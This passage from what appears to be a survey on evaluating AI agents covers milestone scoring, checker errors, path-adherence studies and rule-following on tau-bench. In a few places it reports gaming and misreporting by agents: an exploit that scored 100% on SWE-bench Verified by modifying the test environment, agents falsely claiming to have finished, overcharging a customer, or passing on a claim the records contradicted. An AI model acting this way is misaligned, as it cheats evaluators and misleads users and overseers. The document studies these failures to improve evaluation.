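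Because these checks don't depend on the route, an evaluator can also repeat a task and count successes without comparing the runs. For repeated attempts, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*.

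On Thinkingbox, with 20 attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and succeeded every time on 47.5% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded every time on only about 0.03% of them, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and solved 89.4% of tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it sometimes solved. Its successes on those tasks are evidence that a workable route exists and that the checker accepts the result. If an agent fails a task in all 20 attempts, the task may be too hard for it or the checker may be wrong.

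### What a single verdict leaves out

The usual objection to checking only the end state is that it gives little insight into why an agent failed, as *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues. Liang and colleagues give the example of a wrong calendar entry for a conference. The agent may have converted the time zone incorrectly, overlooked a clash or relied on the wrong one of two messages, and the calendar looks the same in each case.

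Pass-or-fail grading also gives an agent that nearly finished the same score as one that never started. On tasks so hard that almost every run fails, the evaluator can hardly tell the agents apart.

Supporters of state checks reply that the evaluator can check states during the run as well as at the end. A milestone is an event or state that any acceptable run must reach. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of the idea and called milestones "key nodes". In its example, an agent must find the top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The agent may start from the home page or a search engine, and may filter by genre before or after sorting by popularity. The three key nodes are opening the page of upcoming films, applying the genre filter and sorting the list.

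They annotated 542 live web tasks in this way, with an average of 4.5 key nodes and 8.4 recorded steps per task. Where possible, the program identifies a key node by the page's address, because websites change their addresses less often than the arrangement of their buttons. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the key nodes in the test tasks but completed only 23.1% of the tasks.

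A smaller comparison on 40 tasks illustrates what the intermediate scores add. MindAct is a model trained on recordings of web tasks.

| Agent | Steps matched on recordings | Live tasks completed | Live key nodes reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 3 of 40 | 25.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 4 of 40 | 35.4% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 4 of 40 | 41.1% |

The agents completed almost the same number of tasks, so that count can't distinguish them. Judging by key nodes, GPT-4 appears to have got considerably further than MindAct, which scored best on the recordings.

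Reaching more milestones may not help the user. An agent that fills in every field of a booking form but never submits it has reached most of the milestones, but the user still has no booking.

### ToolSandbox's graph of milestones

ToolSandbox, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues at Apple, has a more precise method for scoring milestones. In one of its tasks, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

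1. The settings database shows that mobile service is on.
2. The agent has called search_contacts with the right arguments.
3. The agent has called send_message with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The milestones form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that arrows connect them and following the arrows never leads back to the same milestone. Here, arrows run from milestones 1 and 2 to milestone 3, and from 3 to 4. No arrow connects 1 and 2, so the agent can reach them in either order.

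After the run, a program compares each milestone with a snapshot of the databases at each turn and gives the pair a similarity from 0 to 1. It then looks for the best way to assign the milestones to turns. If there are *m* milestones v₁, …, v_m, and a mapping *f* assigns milestone *i* to the snapshot s_f(i), the score is

score₊ = max over f of (1/m) × [sim(v₁, s_f(1)) + … + sim(v_m, s_f(m))].

The maximum covers only mappings in which the milestones occur in an order that the arrows permit.

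Suppose the agent looks up the contact, tries to send the message, gets an error, switches on mobile service and tries again. The first attempt has the right arguments, but it came before milestone 1, so the program can't use it for milestone 3. The second attempt satisfies milestone 3 and its result satisfies milestone 4, so the agent gets full marks despite the failed attempt.

Similarity allows for small differences where they are harmless. A message's wording can differ slightly, but the phone number must match exactly. The program combines the fields' similarities by taking their geometric mean, which for two fields is the square root of the product. If the phone number is right and the text scores 0.81, the result is 0.9, but a wrong number makes the result 0 however close the text is.

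Averaging still gives credit to a run that ends badly. An agent that finds the right contact, switches on the service and then texts a stranger scores 0.5 because it misses milestones 3 and 4. An agent that stops before sending anything also scores 0.5, though most users would much prefer the second result.

ToolSandbox can deal with such cases through minefields, which are events that must not happen. Minefields can form their own graph, and the program calculates its similarity score, score₋, in the same way. The final score is score₊ if score₋ is 0, and 0 otherwise. In one test, the agent had to work out a time difference but had no way to find the current time. Calling the tool timestamp_diff would have required inventing an argument, so any call to it was a minefield. GPT-4 made the call with an invented time, so it scored 0.

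For the refund, an evaluator could use three milestones: the agent refunds order B, then closes the ticket and notifies the customer, in either sequence. Run 2 would score two thirds because the agent closed the ticket and notified the customer. Adding a minefield for refunding any other order would reduce that score to 0, while Runs 1, 3 and 4 would keep full marks.

A test that mainly checks whether an agent avoids minefields can reward incompetence. On tasks that ToolSandbox makes impossible by withholding a tool, Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 42.0. On tasks that required several tool calls, Mistral-7B scored only 9.5. It often failed to call any tools, including the forbidden ones, and Lu and colleagues describe its high score as a side effect of that failure.

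The milestones do help explain failures. In another ToolSandbox run, GPT-4o ran out of turns before finishing. The milestones it had reached showed that it had handled the phone's settings and found its location, so the problem was that it had used too many turns on those steps.

### Milestones in longer phone tasks

*AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied milestones to 571 phone tasks in Chinese and English, which take 26 steps on average. Evaluators can't access the databases of commercial apps, so the milestones describe what should appear on the screen. Annotators took the milestones from recorded runs, choosing details that later steps were unlikely to change.

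GPT-4o judges the agent's run in segments of, for example, ten steps. If milestones must happen in order, it checks for one at a time. Once it marks a milestone as reached, it starts checking for the next one from the following step. If the order doesn't matter, it checks for the whole group at once.

Cao and colleagues introduced a progress score because nearly all agents had success rates close to zero when they had to complete a whole task. The best success rate was 12.7%, and the best average progress was 50.47%.

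In their procedure, if GPT-4o wrongly judges that the agent hasn't reached an ordered milestone, the program keeps checking for that milestone until the run ends and never checks for the later ones. The agent can therefore lose most of its marks because of one early error by the judge, much as it can after an early divergence in position-by-position comparison. ToolSandbox would deduct marks only for the missing milestone, because its program examines the whole run before assigning any milestones.

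### Good work that checkers reject

The case so far depends on the checker recognising a good result. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having experts review 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. The experts considered 83.8% of the runs passed by the benchmarks' own rules successful, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The rules sometimes rejected a good run because the agent had found a different but equally valid item.

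Experts also make mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* reports that two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time in a subset they both labelled. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that another expert rechecked 30 of the higher-quality successes in the collection and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the user had asked for an item with a picture of a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen one with a mobile screenshot. Even if the same share of all the labelled successes were wrong, and the rules had rejected every one of them, the share of truly good runs that the rules passed would rise from 56% to about 76%, so they would still have rejected nearly a quarter.

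Language models used as judges tend to make the opposite mistake of passing failed runs. The 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested recognised between 71.5% and 89.8% of the successful runs, but at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. In an overall success rate, wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs can partly cancel out. According to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), success rates from its own GPT-4o judge differed from human ones by 5.9% on average, compared with 9.8% for the benchmarks' rules. Such a judge is therefore more useful for estimating an agent's overall success rate than for deciding whether a particular run succeeded.

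A more recent audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), examined only runs that had been scored as failed, 150 in total from five benchmarks. Two language models labelled all 150, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | What the checker examines | Failed runs audited | Good work rejected | Broken tasks |
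|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | answers, page addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | the same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | answers to questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 |

In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On WebArena, an agent was marked as failing after it correctly listed the five posts it had been asked for.

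The checks on business records had no errors in this sample, which somewhat supports comparing databases. In *AgentRewardBench*, too, the experts agreed with every pass that WorkArena's rules gave. But a true error rate above 10% could still produce no errors in 24 runs, and the OSWorld results show that state checks can also miss valid alternatives.

The 10.7% is the share of failures that were really good work, while the 44% from *AgentRewardBench* is the share of good runs that were rejected, so the two figures are compatible. Suppose 25 of every 100 runs are good, and the checker makes mistakes at the rates that *AgentRewardBench* implies. It rejects about 11 good runs and 72 bad ones, so 13% of its rejections are wrong, which is close to the 10.7%. Now suppose a better agent gets 80 of 100 runs right, and the checker rejects good and bad runs at the same rates. It rejects about 35 good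 runs and 19 bad ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections are wrong. A narrow checker that was tolerable for weak agents can therefore become the main source of apparent failures for strong ones.

### Bad work that checkers accept

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they couldn't find false passes. Evidence about software tests shows that false passes are common too. *KernelAudit* (2026) examined six programs that test GPU kernels, small pieces of code that run on graphics chips. The programs accepted between 43.2% and 80.5% of the faulty kernels in one collection. Across all the collections, they rejected between 9 and 21 of 172 correct kernels. KernelGYM, the program that rejected the fewest correct kernels, also accepted the largest share of faulty ones, as one would expect from a lenient test.

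Some tests don't check the work that the task was meant to require. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task that required agents to write a program simulating fluid flow. Such programs normally divide space into a grid and calculate the flow from cell to cell. A 134-line program with no grid got full marks. It evaluated formulas for the correct solutions, which were given in the task description, and reported a fixed zero for a quantity it should have calculated.

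SWE-bench, the source of the coding tasks in several earlier experiments, has had some tests that were too strict and others that were too lenient. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. They discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. A year later, reviewers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

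An agent may also be able to interfere with the check. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official checker ran its tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted the result.

### Milestones that prescribe a route

A badly chosen milestone penalises an agent for taking a different valid route, which is the problem milestones were meant to solve. In ToolSandbox's text-message task, milestone 2 requires a call to search_contacts. An agent that found the right number in an old message and sent the right text would score at most 0.75. Similarly, an evaluator who made find_customer a milestone for the refund would penalise Run 3, in which the agent didn't need that call.

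The Rotten Tomatoes example has the same flaw. An agent could read the whole list of upcoming films and pick out the top-rated adventure films itself. It would answer correctly but miss the key nodes for filtering and sorting. A state that the result depends on is therefore a safer milestone than an action that usually leads to it, unless a rule requires the action.

Defining these intermediate states takes work. Lu and colleagues say that writing ToolSandbox's milestones required deep knowledge of its tools and many rounds of revision. Pan and colleagues selected 780 web tasks, then discarded 142 that were ambiguous or for which they couldn't define clear key nodes. Their results therefore apply mainly to tasks with recognisable intermediate steps.

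### Testing the checker

Evaluators can find many of these faults by running the checker on submissions whose quality they already know. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, tested its checkers this way. After review and repair, they accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample and all 85 alternative solutions, and rejected all 21 empty submissions. The alternative solutions are especially useful because a checker that accepts only one route or one form of answer will pass the reference solution but reject the alternatives.

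Testing checkers written by language models on the reference solution alone exposes many faults, because a checker that rejects every submission for its task will also reject a correct one. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that such checkers accounted for between 87.9% and 96.0% of wrongful rejections.

Without these tests, people tend to blame the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* lists 28 defects in its own checkers, 24 of which caused good work to be rejected. In all but one case, the researchers at first blamed the model. They now suspect the benchmark whenever several separately written solutions agree with one another but not with the checker, although the models could share a mistake.

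Empty submissions are too easy a test of whether a checker rejects bad work. Zhang and colleagues also used near misses. They removed one added line from a correct software fix, removed the last database change from an agent's customer-service run, and corrupted one file in an otherwise correct result. If the official checker passed a submission they had meant to be wrong, they examined it by hand, since the missing part might not have mattered.

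## Is leaving the usual path a sign of failure?

A state check passes any run that reaches the right result, but an overseer may want a warning before the run ends. If most successful runs of a task take similar steps, an agent that departs from those steps may be more likely to fail.

Defenders of path comparison argue that agents have few workable ways to order their actions, since they must read a file before editing it and find data before submitting it. Yagubyan recommends comparing only the agent's first two tool calls with a reference, because most first divergences occur there. Critics reply that competent agents often find other routes, so this check would raise many false alarms. The early timing of most divergences doesn't show how many lead to failure.

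Some evidence links consistency with success. Mehta found that when a model used at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs on a question, it was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was right 41–65% of the time. Much of this gap exists because agents tend to repeat the same actions across runs of an easy question and also get it right. Adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between variety and correctness was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and practically zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

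Agents can also be consistently wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions that it approached in much the same way every time. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes 21 questions out of 94 on which an agent gave the same answer in at least 60% of its runs but was right in at most 20%.

### Lee's study of Toolathlon

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) controls for task difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The runs come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications. A task takes about 20 turns on average. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three runs, 286 succeeded every time and 1,485 failed every time. The other 515 had mixed results, and Lee had enough data to analyse 488 of them.

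For each task, Lee defines a consensus tool set, which contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs. When scoring a model, Lee leaves out successful runs by models of the same family, so that no model helps to set its own standard. If *T* is the set of tools used in a run and *C* is the consensus set, the run's adherence is their Jaccard similarity:

J(T, C) = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|.

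The Jaccard similarity of two sets of tools is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no tools in common.

Suppose that each of the eight tools in the refund recording appears in more than half of the successful refunds, and that no other tool does. The four runs from the earlier sections then score as follows:

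| | Run 1: extra search | Run 2: wrong order | Run 3: shortcut | Run 4: no policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in both sets | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Tools in at least one set | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The measure ignores arguments, order and repetition, so the wrong refund gets a perfect score. The valid shortcut gets the lowest score. Whether adherence is a useful warning therefore depends on how often such cases occur in practice.

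In the 488 mixed combinations, successful runs were closer to the consensus than failed ones by an average of 0.060 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The gap was 0.053 when Lee adjusted for run length, and 0.036 when Lee counted only tools whose names don't refer to the task's subject. It was positive for all 11 model families, though almost zero for DeepSeek's models.

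Adherence to the usual path is weakly related to success. Successful runs were closer to the consensus than the average failed run in 59.8% of the combinations, so adherence is a poor guide to the outcome of any single run. In the mixed combinations, average adherence was 0.644 for successful runs and 0.585 for failed ones, so most successful agents were also some way off the usual path.

Lee says a task has a strong canonical path if the average similarity between its successful runs is above 0.6, which is true of 58% of tasks. Two runs that use eight tools each have a similarity of 0.6 if they share six, so even on these tasks a quarter of each run's tools may be missing from the other. On a subway-planning task, failed runs were 0.115 closer to the consensus than successful ones.

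### When the gap appears

If most failures came from an early departure, successful and failed runs should differ early. Lee measured adherence at five points, using 454 of the combinations. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
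| 25% | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.039 | below 0.0001 |

The gap is indistinguishable from zero through the first half of the run, and more than half of the final gap appears in the last quarter. How early an agent first used a tool outside the consensus didn't predict whether it succeeded (r = −0.020, p = 0.61). When a model's three runs began with different tools, the runs with the less common first choice succeeded 51.3% of the time, about average for mixed combinations.

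These results are strong evidence against treating an early divergence as a warning in itself. They also weaken the case for checking only the first two calls, at least if the check compares tool names. Randomness alone usually makes two runs of the same agent differ early.

Lee goes further and concludes that failure comes from gradual drift rather than a single early mistake. The data don't establish that, because an agent can make many mistakes while still choosing the right tool. In the refund example, the agent in Run 2 uses the right tool at step 3 but opens the wrong order, and its adherence never falls. The estimate at the halfway point is also compatible with a gap of up to 0.026, two thirds of the final gap.

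Measuring progress as a percentage creates another difficulty, because the same step falls at different percentages in runs of different lengths. In Lee's example, the agent has to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The successful run took six steps. The failed run began the same way, switched to the wrong tool for fetching web pages at step 6, and made 32 more calls outside the consensus but never wrote the required file. Step 6 was the end of the successful run but only about a sixth of the way through the failed one. Lee presents this as an example of compounding drift, but it could equally be an example of one early mistake.

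### Does departure cause failure?

Lee argues that the relation between adherence and success is causal, because only random sampling differs between runs of the same model on the same task. The design rules out the model's ability and the task's difficulty as explanations, but chance can affect both adherence and success. For example, an agent that happens to misread a file may use unusual tools to look for data it already has, and then submit a wrong answer. The misreading would have caused both the departure and the failure. Lee acknowledges that the study can't exclude an unobserved cause of this kind.

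Failure can also lower adherence. The consensus set for the GitHub task has three tools, which fetch the data, write the file and mark the task as finished. Suppose the agent in the failed run used the right fetching tool, a wrong one and no others. Its adherence would be 1/4, or 0.25. Without the wrong tool, its adherence would be 1/3, or 0.33. Most of the loss from a perfect score therefore comes from the two tools the agent didn't reach because the run was failing.

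The timing of the gap fits this explanation well, since the final tools can be missing only from the end of a failed run. Adjusting for length doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can make dozens of calls and still never write the file. A better test would separate the two parts of the score, because omitting a consensus tool doesn't change how many tools from outside the consensus a run uses. If failed runs also used more outside tools than successful ones, omission couldn't be the whole explanation. Lee doesn't report this comparison.

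Lee also tried a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups change after an event that affects one of them, in this case the first call outside the consensus. The method assumes that the groups would have developed in the same way without the event (parallel trends). That assumption failed because agents that departed early already had adherence 0.158 lower before they departed, which Lee takes as a sign that they were already drifting.

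The formula suggests a simpler reason. Before an agent's first call outside the consensus, every tool it has used is in the consensus set, so its adherence is the share of that set it has used so far. In the refund example, an agent that departs at its second call has used one tool of eight before departing and scores 0.125. An agent that departs at its sixth may have used five and score 0.625, though neither has drifted. If Lee applied the same formula here, the difference before departure is at least partly due to having made fewer calls. Either way, a failed parallel-trends test means that we can't use the analysis to determine what departure does, and it isn't evidence for gradual drift.

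The strongest evidence for drift is that departures come in clusters. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, the chance that a call was off-consensus rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%, when the previous call was also off-consensus. Sinha and colleagues showed a possible mechanism, which is that a model's earlier errors can cause further ones. In their experiments, models also stayed accurate for longer if they could see only their most recent turns.

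But a call outside the consensus isn't necessarily an error. An agent on a different valid route may need the same unusual tool several times in a row. Retries can also produce clusters, and Lee reports that agents retry the tool that has just failed after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeds. The clustering was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points), so it doesn't by itself show that a run is failing. Adding the 22.7 points to the baseline gives a probability of about 41% that the next call will also be outside the consensus, so the agent is still more likely than not to use a consensus tool next.

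### The restart estimate

Lee proposes a monitor that checks adherence three quarters of the way through each run and restarts the lowest-scoring third of runs. Using a statistical model, Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, but did not test it by restarting any runs.

The calculation assumes that a restarted run will be as close to the consensus as the same model's successful runs on that task, and that its chance of success will rise accordingly. Lee calls this conservative, but a restarted agent can fail again. Of the mixed combinations, 267 had one success in three runs and 248 had two, an average success rate of 49.4%. If restarted runs succeeded only at this average rate, the gain would be about 4.5 points, roughly half the estimate. It would be smaller still if the monitor mostly flagged harder tasks.

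The estimate also covers only combinations with mixed results, which make up 22.5% of the total and which a real monitor couldn't identify in advance. Restarting a third of them for a gain of 8.8 points would raise the success rate of the whole benchmark by about 0.7 points, if restarts elsewhere had no effect. Each restart would discard three quarters of a run and wouldn't undo any emails or refunds the agent had already sent.

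A trial would need a control group, because some failed runs succeed on a second attempt whatever the monitor does. *MASIF* (2026) reports an example from systems in which several agents work together. In one configuration, which solved mathematics problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed without any repair. A test of Lee's monitor should therefore compare it with restarting the same number of runs at random.

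The evaluator should also let a copy of each flagged run continue unchanged. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tests recovery methods this way, starting two copies of a run from the same state and applying the method to only one. The comparison shows when a method hurts as well as when it helps, since some flagged runs would have succeeded if left alone.

### Correct plans that leave the reference

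Critics can point to direct evidence that some departures are good. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models plan, using 4,209 cases in which a model writes either a complete plan or its next few steps. The researchers checked their automated judges against human verdicts on 720 answers. They identified 213 correct answers that followed the reference and 54 that were "correct but different", about a fifth of these 267. The human scores imply about 414 correct answers among the 720, so the two groups don't include them all, and the fraction isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. People also judged the plans without anyone carrying them out.

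Their scoring rules accept a different route if it is feasible and meets the task's constraints. A plan counts as a logic error only if it has a defect, such as using a result that no earlier step has produced. Gemini 3 Pro, their main judge, agreed with people on 92.6% of the answers that differed from the reference and 98.1% of those that followed it. Each group had only about four disagreements, too few to show much of a bias. GPT-5 agreed with people more often on the answers that differed.

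Without the reference, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with people across all 720 answers fell from 92.2% to 80.8%. A reference can evidently help a judge understand a task even if the judge doesn't require the agent to follow it.

Even when good alternatives exist, departing from the reference can still be a warning sign. Whether it is depends on what share of departures are good, which in turn depends on how capable the agent is. Suppose that a fifth of an agent's correct plans depart from the reference and that all its wrong plans do. If the agent is right 60 times in 100, it produces 12 good departures and 40 bad ones, so 77% of departures are failures. If it is right 95 times in 100, it produces 19 good departures and 5 bad ones, so only 21% are failures. Defenders and critics could therefore both be right about different agents, and a warning that worked on last year's model may produce mostly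 false alarms on its successor.

### Forcing a departure

Testing whether leaving the usual path causes failure requires an experiment in which the evaluator controls when the agent departs. Lee suggests copying a run at the 75% point, letting one copy continue unchanged, and either resetting the other to a sequence of consensus tools or prompting it towards them. This would test whether the intervention helps. But steering an agent to the right tools also gives it part of the solution, so an improvement wouldn't prove that leaving the path had caused the failure.

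A cleaner test would force the agent off its usual path. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, developed most of the method this needs, but used it to test whether a model can repair another agent's failed run. They restore the environment to its state before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five continuations that keep the original action, which removes any success that comes merely from trying again.

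An evaluator could adapt this by restoring runs at early and late points, and continuing each one in several ways:

1. The agent's own consensus action goes ahead, as the control.
2. A harmless action outside the consensus replaces it, such as an unnecessary search.
3. The first step of another workable route replaces it.
4. A real error replaces it, made with a consensus tool, such as opening the wrong order.

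The replacements should be actions the agent sometimes chooses at that point, since it might react oddly to a call it would never have made. Comparing each kind of departure with the control would show how much it changes the prefix value, the agent's chance of succeeding from there. If harmless departures lowered that chance, the result would strongly support Lee's account of drift. If only real errors lowered it, departure would be at most a symptom, and a monitor would do better to look for the errors.

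The closest experiment so far is by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They replayed parts of earlier runs, including the tool calls, and then let an agent continue from the resulting state. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a simulation, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate above its usual level, while steps from a failed run left it close to that level. In tasks that required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown compound, the success rate improved only when the agent received nearly all of a successful run.

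This suggests that agents can often recover from a poor start in procedural tasks, and that a good start does little to prevent failure in harder ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the usual path, because the opening of a failed run may contain no unusual steps or mistakes.

A proper test would need about 1,400 independent continuations in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, if the true effect were 5.3 points, as Lee estimated, and the success rate were near 50%.

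## Is a correct end state enough?

Run 4 of the refund example passes a state check even though the agent never consulted the refund policy. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies runs like this, in which an agent skips a check that the policy requires and gets the right result by luck.

Real agents do this too. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which an agent cancelled two flight reservations. The rules required it to first check whether the customer had already taken any of the flights, but it didn't. The benchmark gave it full marks because cancelling was the expected result.

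Critics of end-state scoring would fail both runs, because the next customer's order or reservation may not qualify. Defenders can reply that this customer got the right result and nobody lost anything.

### What leaves no trace in a database

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reads, which retrieve information, writes, which change the environment, and messages to the user. Only writes change the state. If wₜ is a write at step *t*, and F stands for the way the environment responds to writes, then

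sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, wₜ),

while sₜ₊₁ = sₜ at any step where the agent only reads or sends a message. Two runs that start in the same state and make the same writes in the same order therefore end in the same state, whatever the agent read or said along the way. In the refund example, the writes are refund(B) and update_ticket. Run 4 contains both, and the policy check it lacks is only a read.

An end-state check also misses improper reads. If an agent opens a stranger's payment details while handling the refund, the read changes no order or ticket. Nor does a false statement, such as telling the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow when it takes ten days. τ-bench checks the agent's messages only for certain required facts.

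An end-state check can miss even an attempted write. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an agent that tried to pay a fare difference with a gift card after wrongly concluding that the card would cover it. The booking system rejected the payment, so the database didn't change and the run got full marks.

### Corrupt success on τ-bench

A corrupt success is a run that reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule on the way. To find out how common such runs are, Cao, Driouich and Thomas developed Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which scores an agent on four axes. Utility is whether the agent completed the task, and efficiency is how much time and text and how many calls it needed. Interaction quality is how well it served the user, and procedural integrity is whether it followed the rules and told the truth.

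From the last two axes they take six yes-or-no tests:

- Policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the rules.
- Policy faithfulness: what it told the user about the rules was correct.
- Execution consistency: it did what it claimed to have done.
- Data faithfulness: it correctly reported the data that its tools returned.
- Intent adherence: it respected the user's stated wishes.
- Question fulfilment: it answered each direct question or explained why it couldn't.

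If *U* is 1 for a run that the benchmark passes and 0 for any other, and each test *I* is 1 or 0, the stricter score is

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf.

The researchers call this a gate because failing any test reduces the score to 0. They ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged whether each run passed the six tests, using the transcript, the company's policy and the task's expected result.

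| Model | Tasks | Success on τ-bench | Success after the gate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral's model scores higher than Kimi's before the gate is applied and lower afterwards. The gate also lowers GPT-5's estimated chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a shop task from 58% to 24%, and no other result after the gate is above 24%.

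In one of the airline runs, a customer asked Mistral's model for an upgrade from basic economy to economy. The agent said this would cost $69, the customer agreed, and the agent charged $209. The run passed because the upgrade itself was correct. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but transferred the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The correct end state was an unchanged database, so this run also passed. The colleague might have relied on the note and paid compensation the customer wasn't entitled to.

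The range of 27% to 78% combines false statements with forbidden actions. Of the 131 airline successes that the judge flagged, only 50 failed the policy compliance test. They account for about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's, and some involved improper offers to customers rather than improper changes to bookings. *LEANGUARD* (2026) defined violations more narrowly, as tool calls that broke the policy. Its judge, also a language model, flagged such calls in 9.7% of runs on τ²-bench. The two studies used different models, and the 9.7% covers failed runs too, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a rate of corrupt success is hard to interpret without knowing which rules it covers.

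### Errors by the judge and the benchmark

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models compared, and it ranked first. It also ranked first before the gate was applied, so the ranking may be accurate, but a model could miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

The researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed 124 of them as corrupt, so false alarms make little difference. Without them, GPT-5's share on the airline tasks would be 25% instead of 27%. But the researchers did not systematically reread the successes that the judge passed, so nobody knows how many violations it missed. The true rates could be higher, and if GPT-5 missed more violations in its own runs than in others, the gap between the models could be smaller.

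There is some reason to expect judges to miss some corrupt successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five language models as judges of false success, in which an agent reports finishing a task it failed. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 on τ²-bench with any of the instructions tried, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. Corrupt successes differ from false ones in that their end state is correct, but the test of execution consistency also requires a judge to compare what the agent said with what it did.

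The manual check has a weakness too, because people evidently don't always interpret a policy consistently. On one airline task, GPT-5 and Mistral's model both told the customer that she couldn't add travel insurance after booking. Cao, Driouich and Thomas describe this as correct in GPT-5's run and as a violation in Mistral's. Mistral's run had other faults, so the verdict on it stands.

The same task also exposed a flaw in τ-bench. The customer has a family emergency and wants to cancel or change a ticket that allows neither, so the expected result is an unchanged database. GPT-5 refused both requests and then offered to book her a new flight, which the policy permits. She accepted, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking. It received full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have received 0 because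 any change to the database counted as a failure, even though the task's written criteria only forbade cancelling or changing the old reservation.

The judge flagged this run partly because the agent hadn't made the booking it had agreed to make, which wasn't the agent's fault. But the agent had also tried to transfer the customer to a human after she had refused a transfer, which was a real violation.

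### Writes that nobody authorised

A program can check what an agent wrote to a database, whereas judging what the agent said requires interpretation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a starting state, a list of the writes the user has authorised and, usually, a goal. After a run, a program extracts every successful write and replays them on the starting state to check whether the agent reached the goal. It then compares each write with the list.

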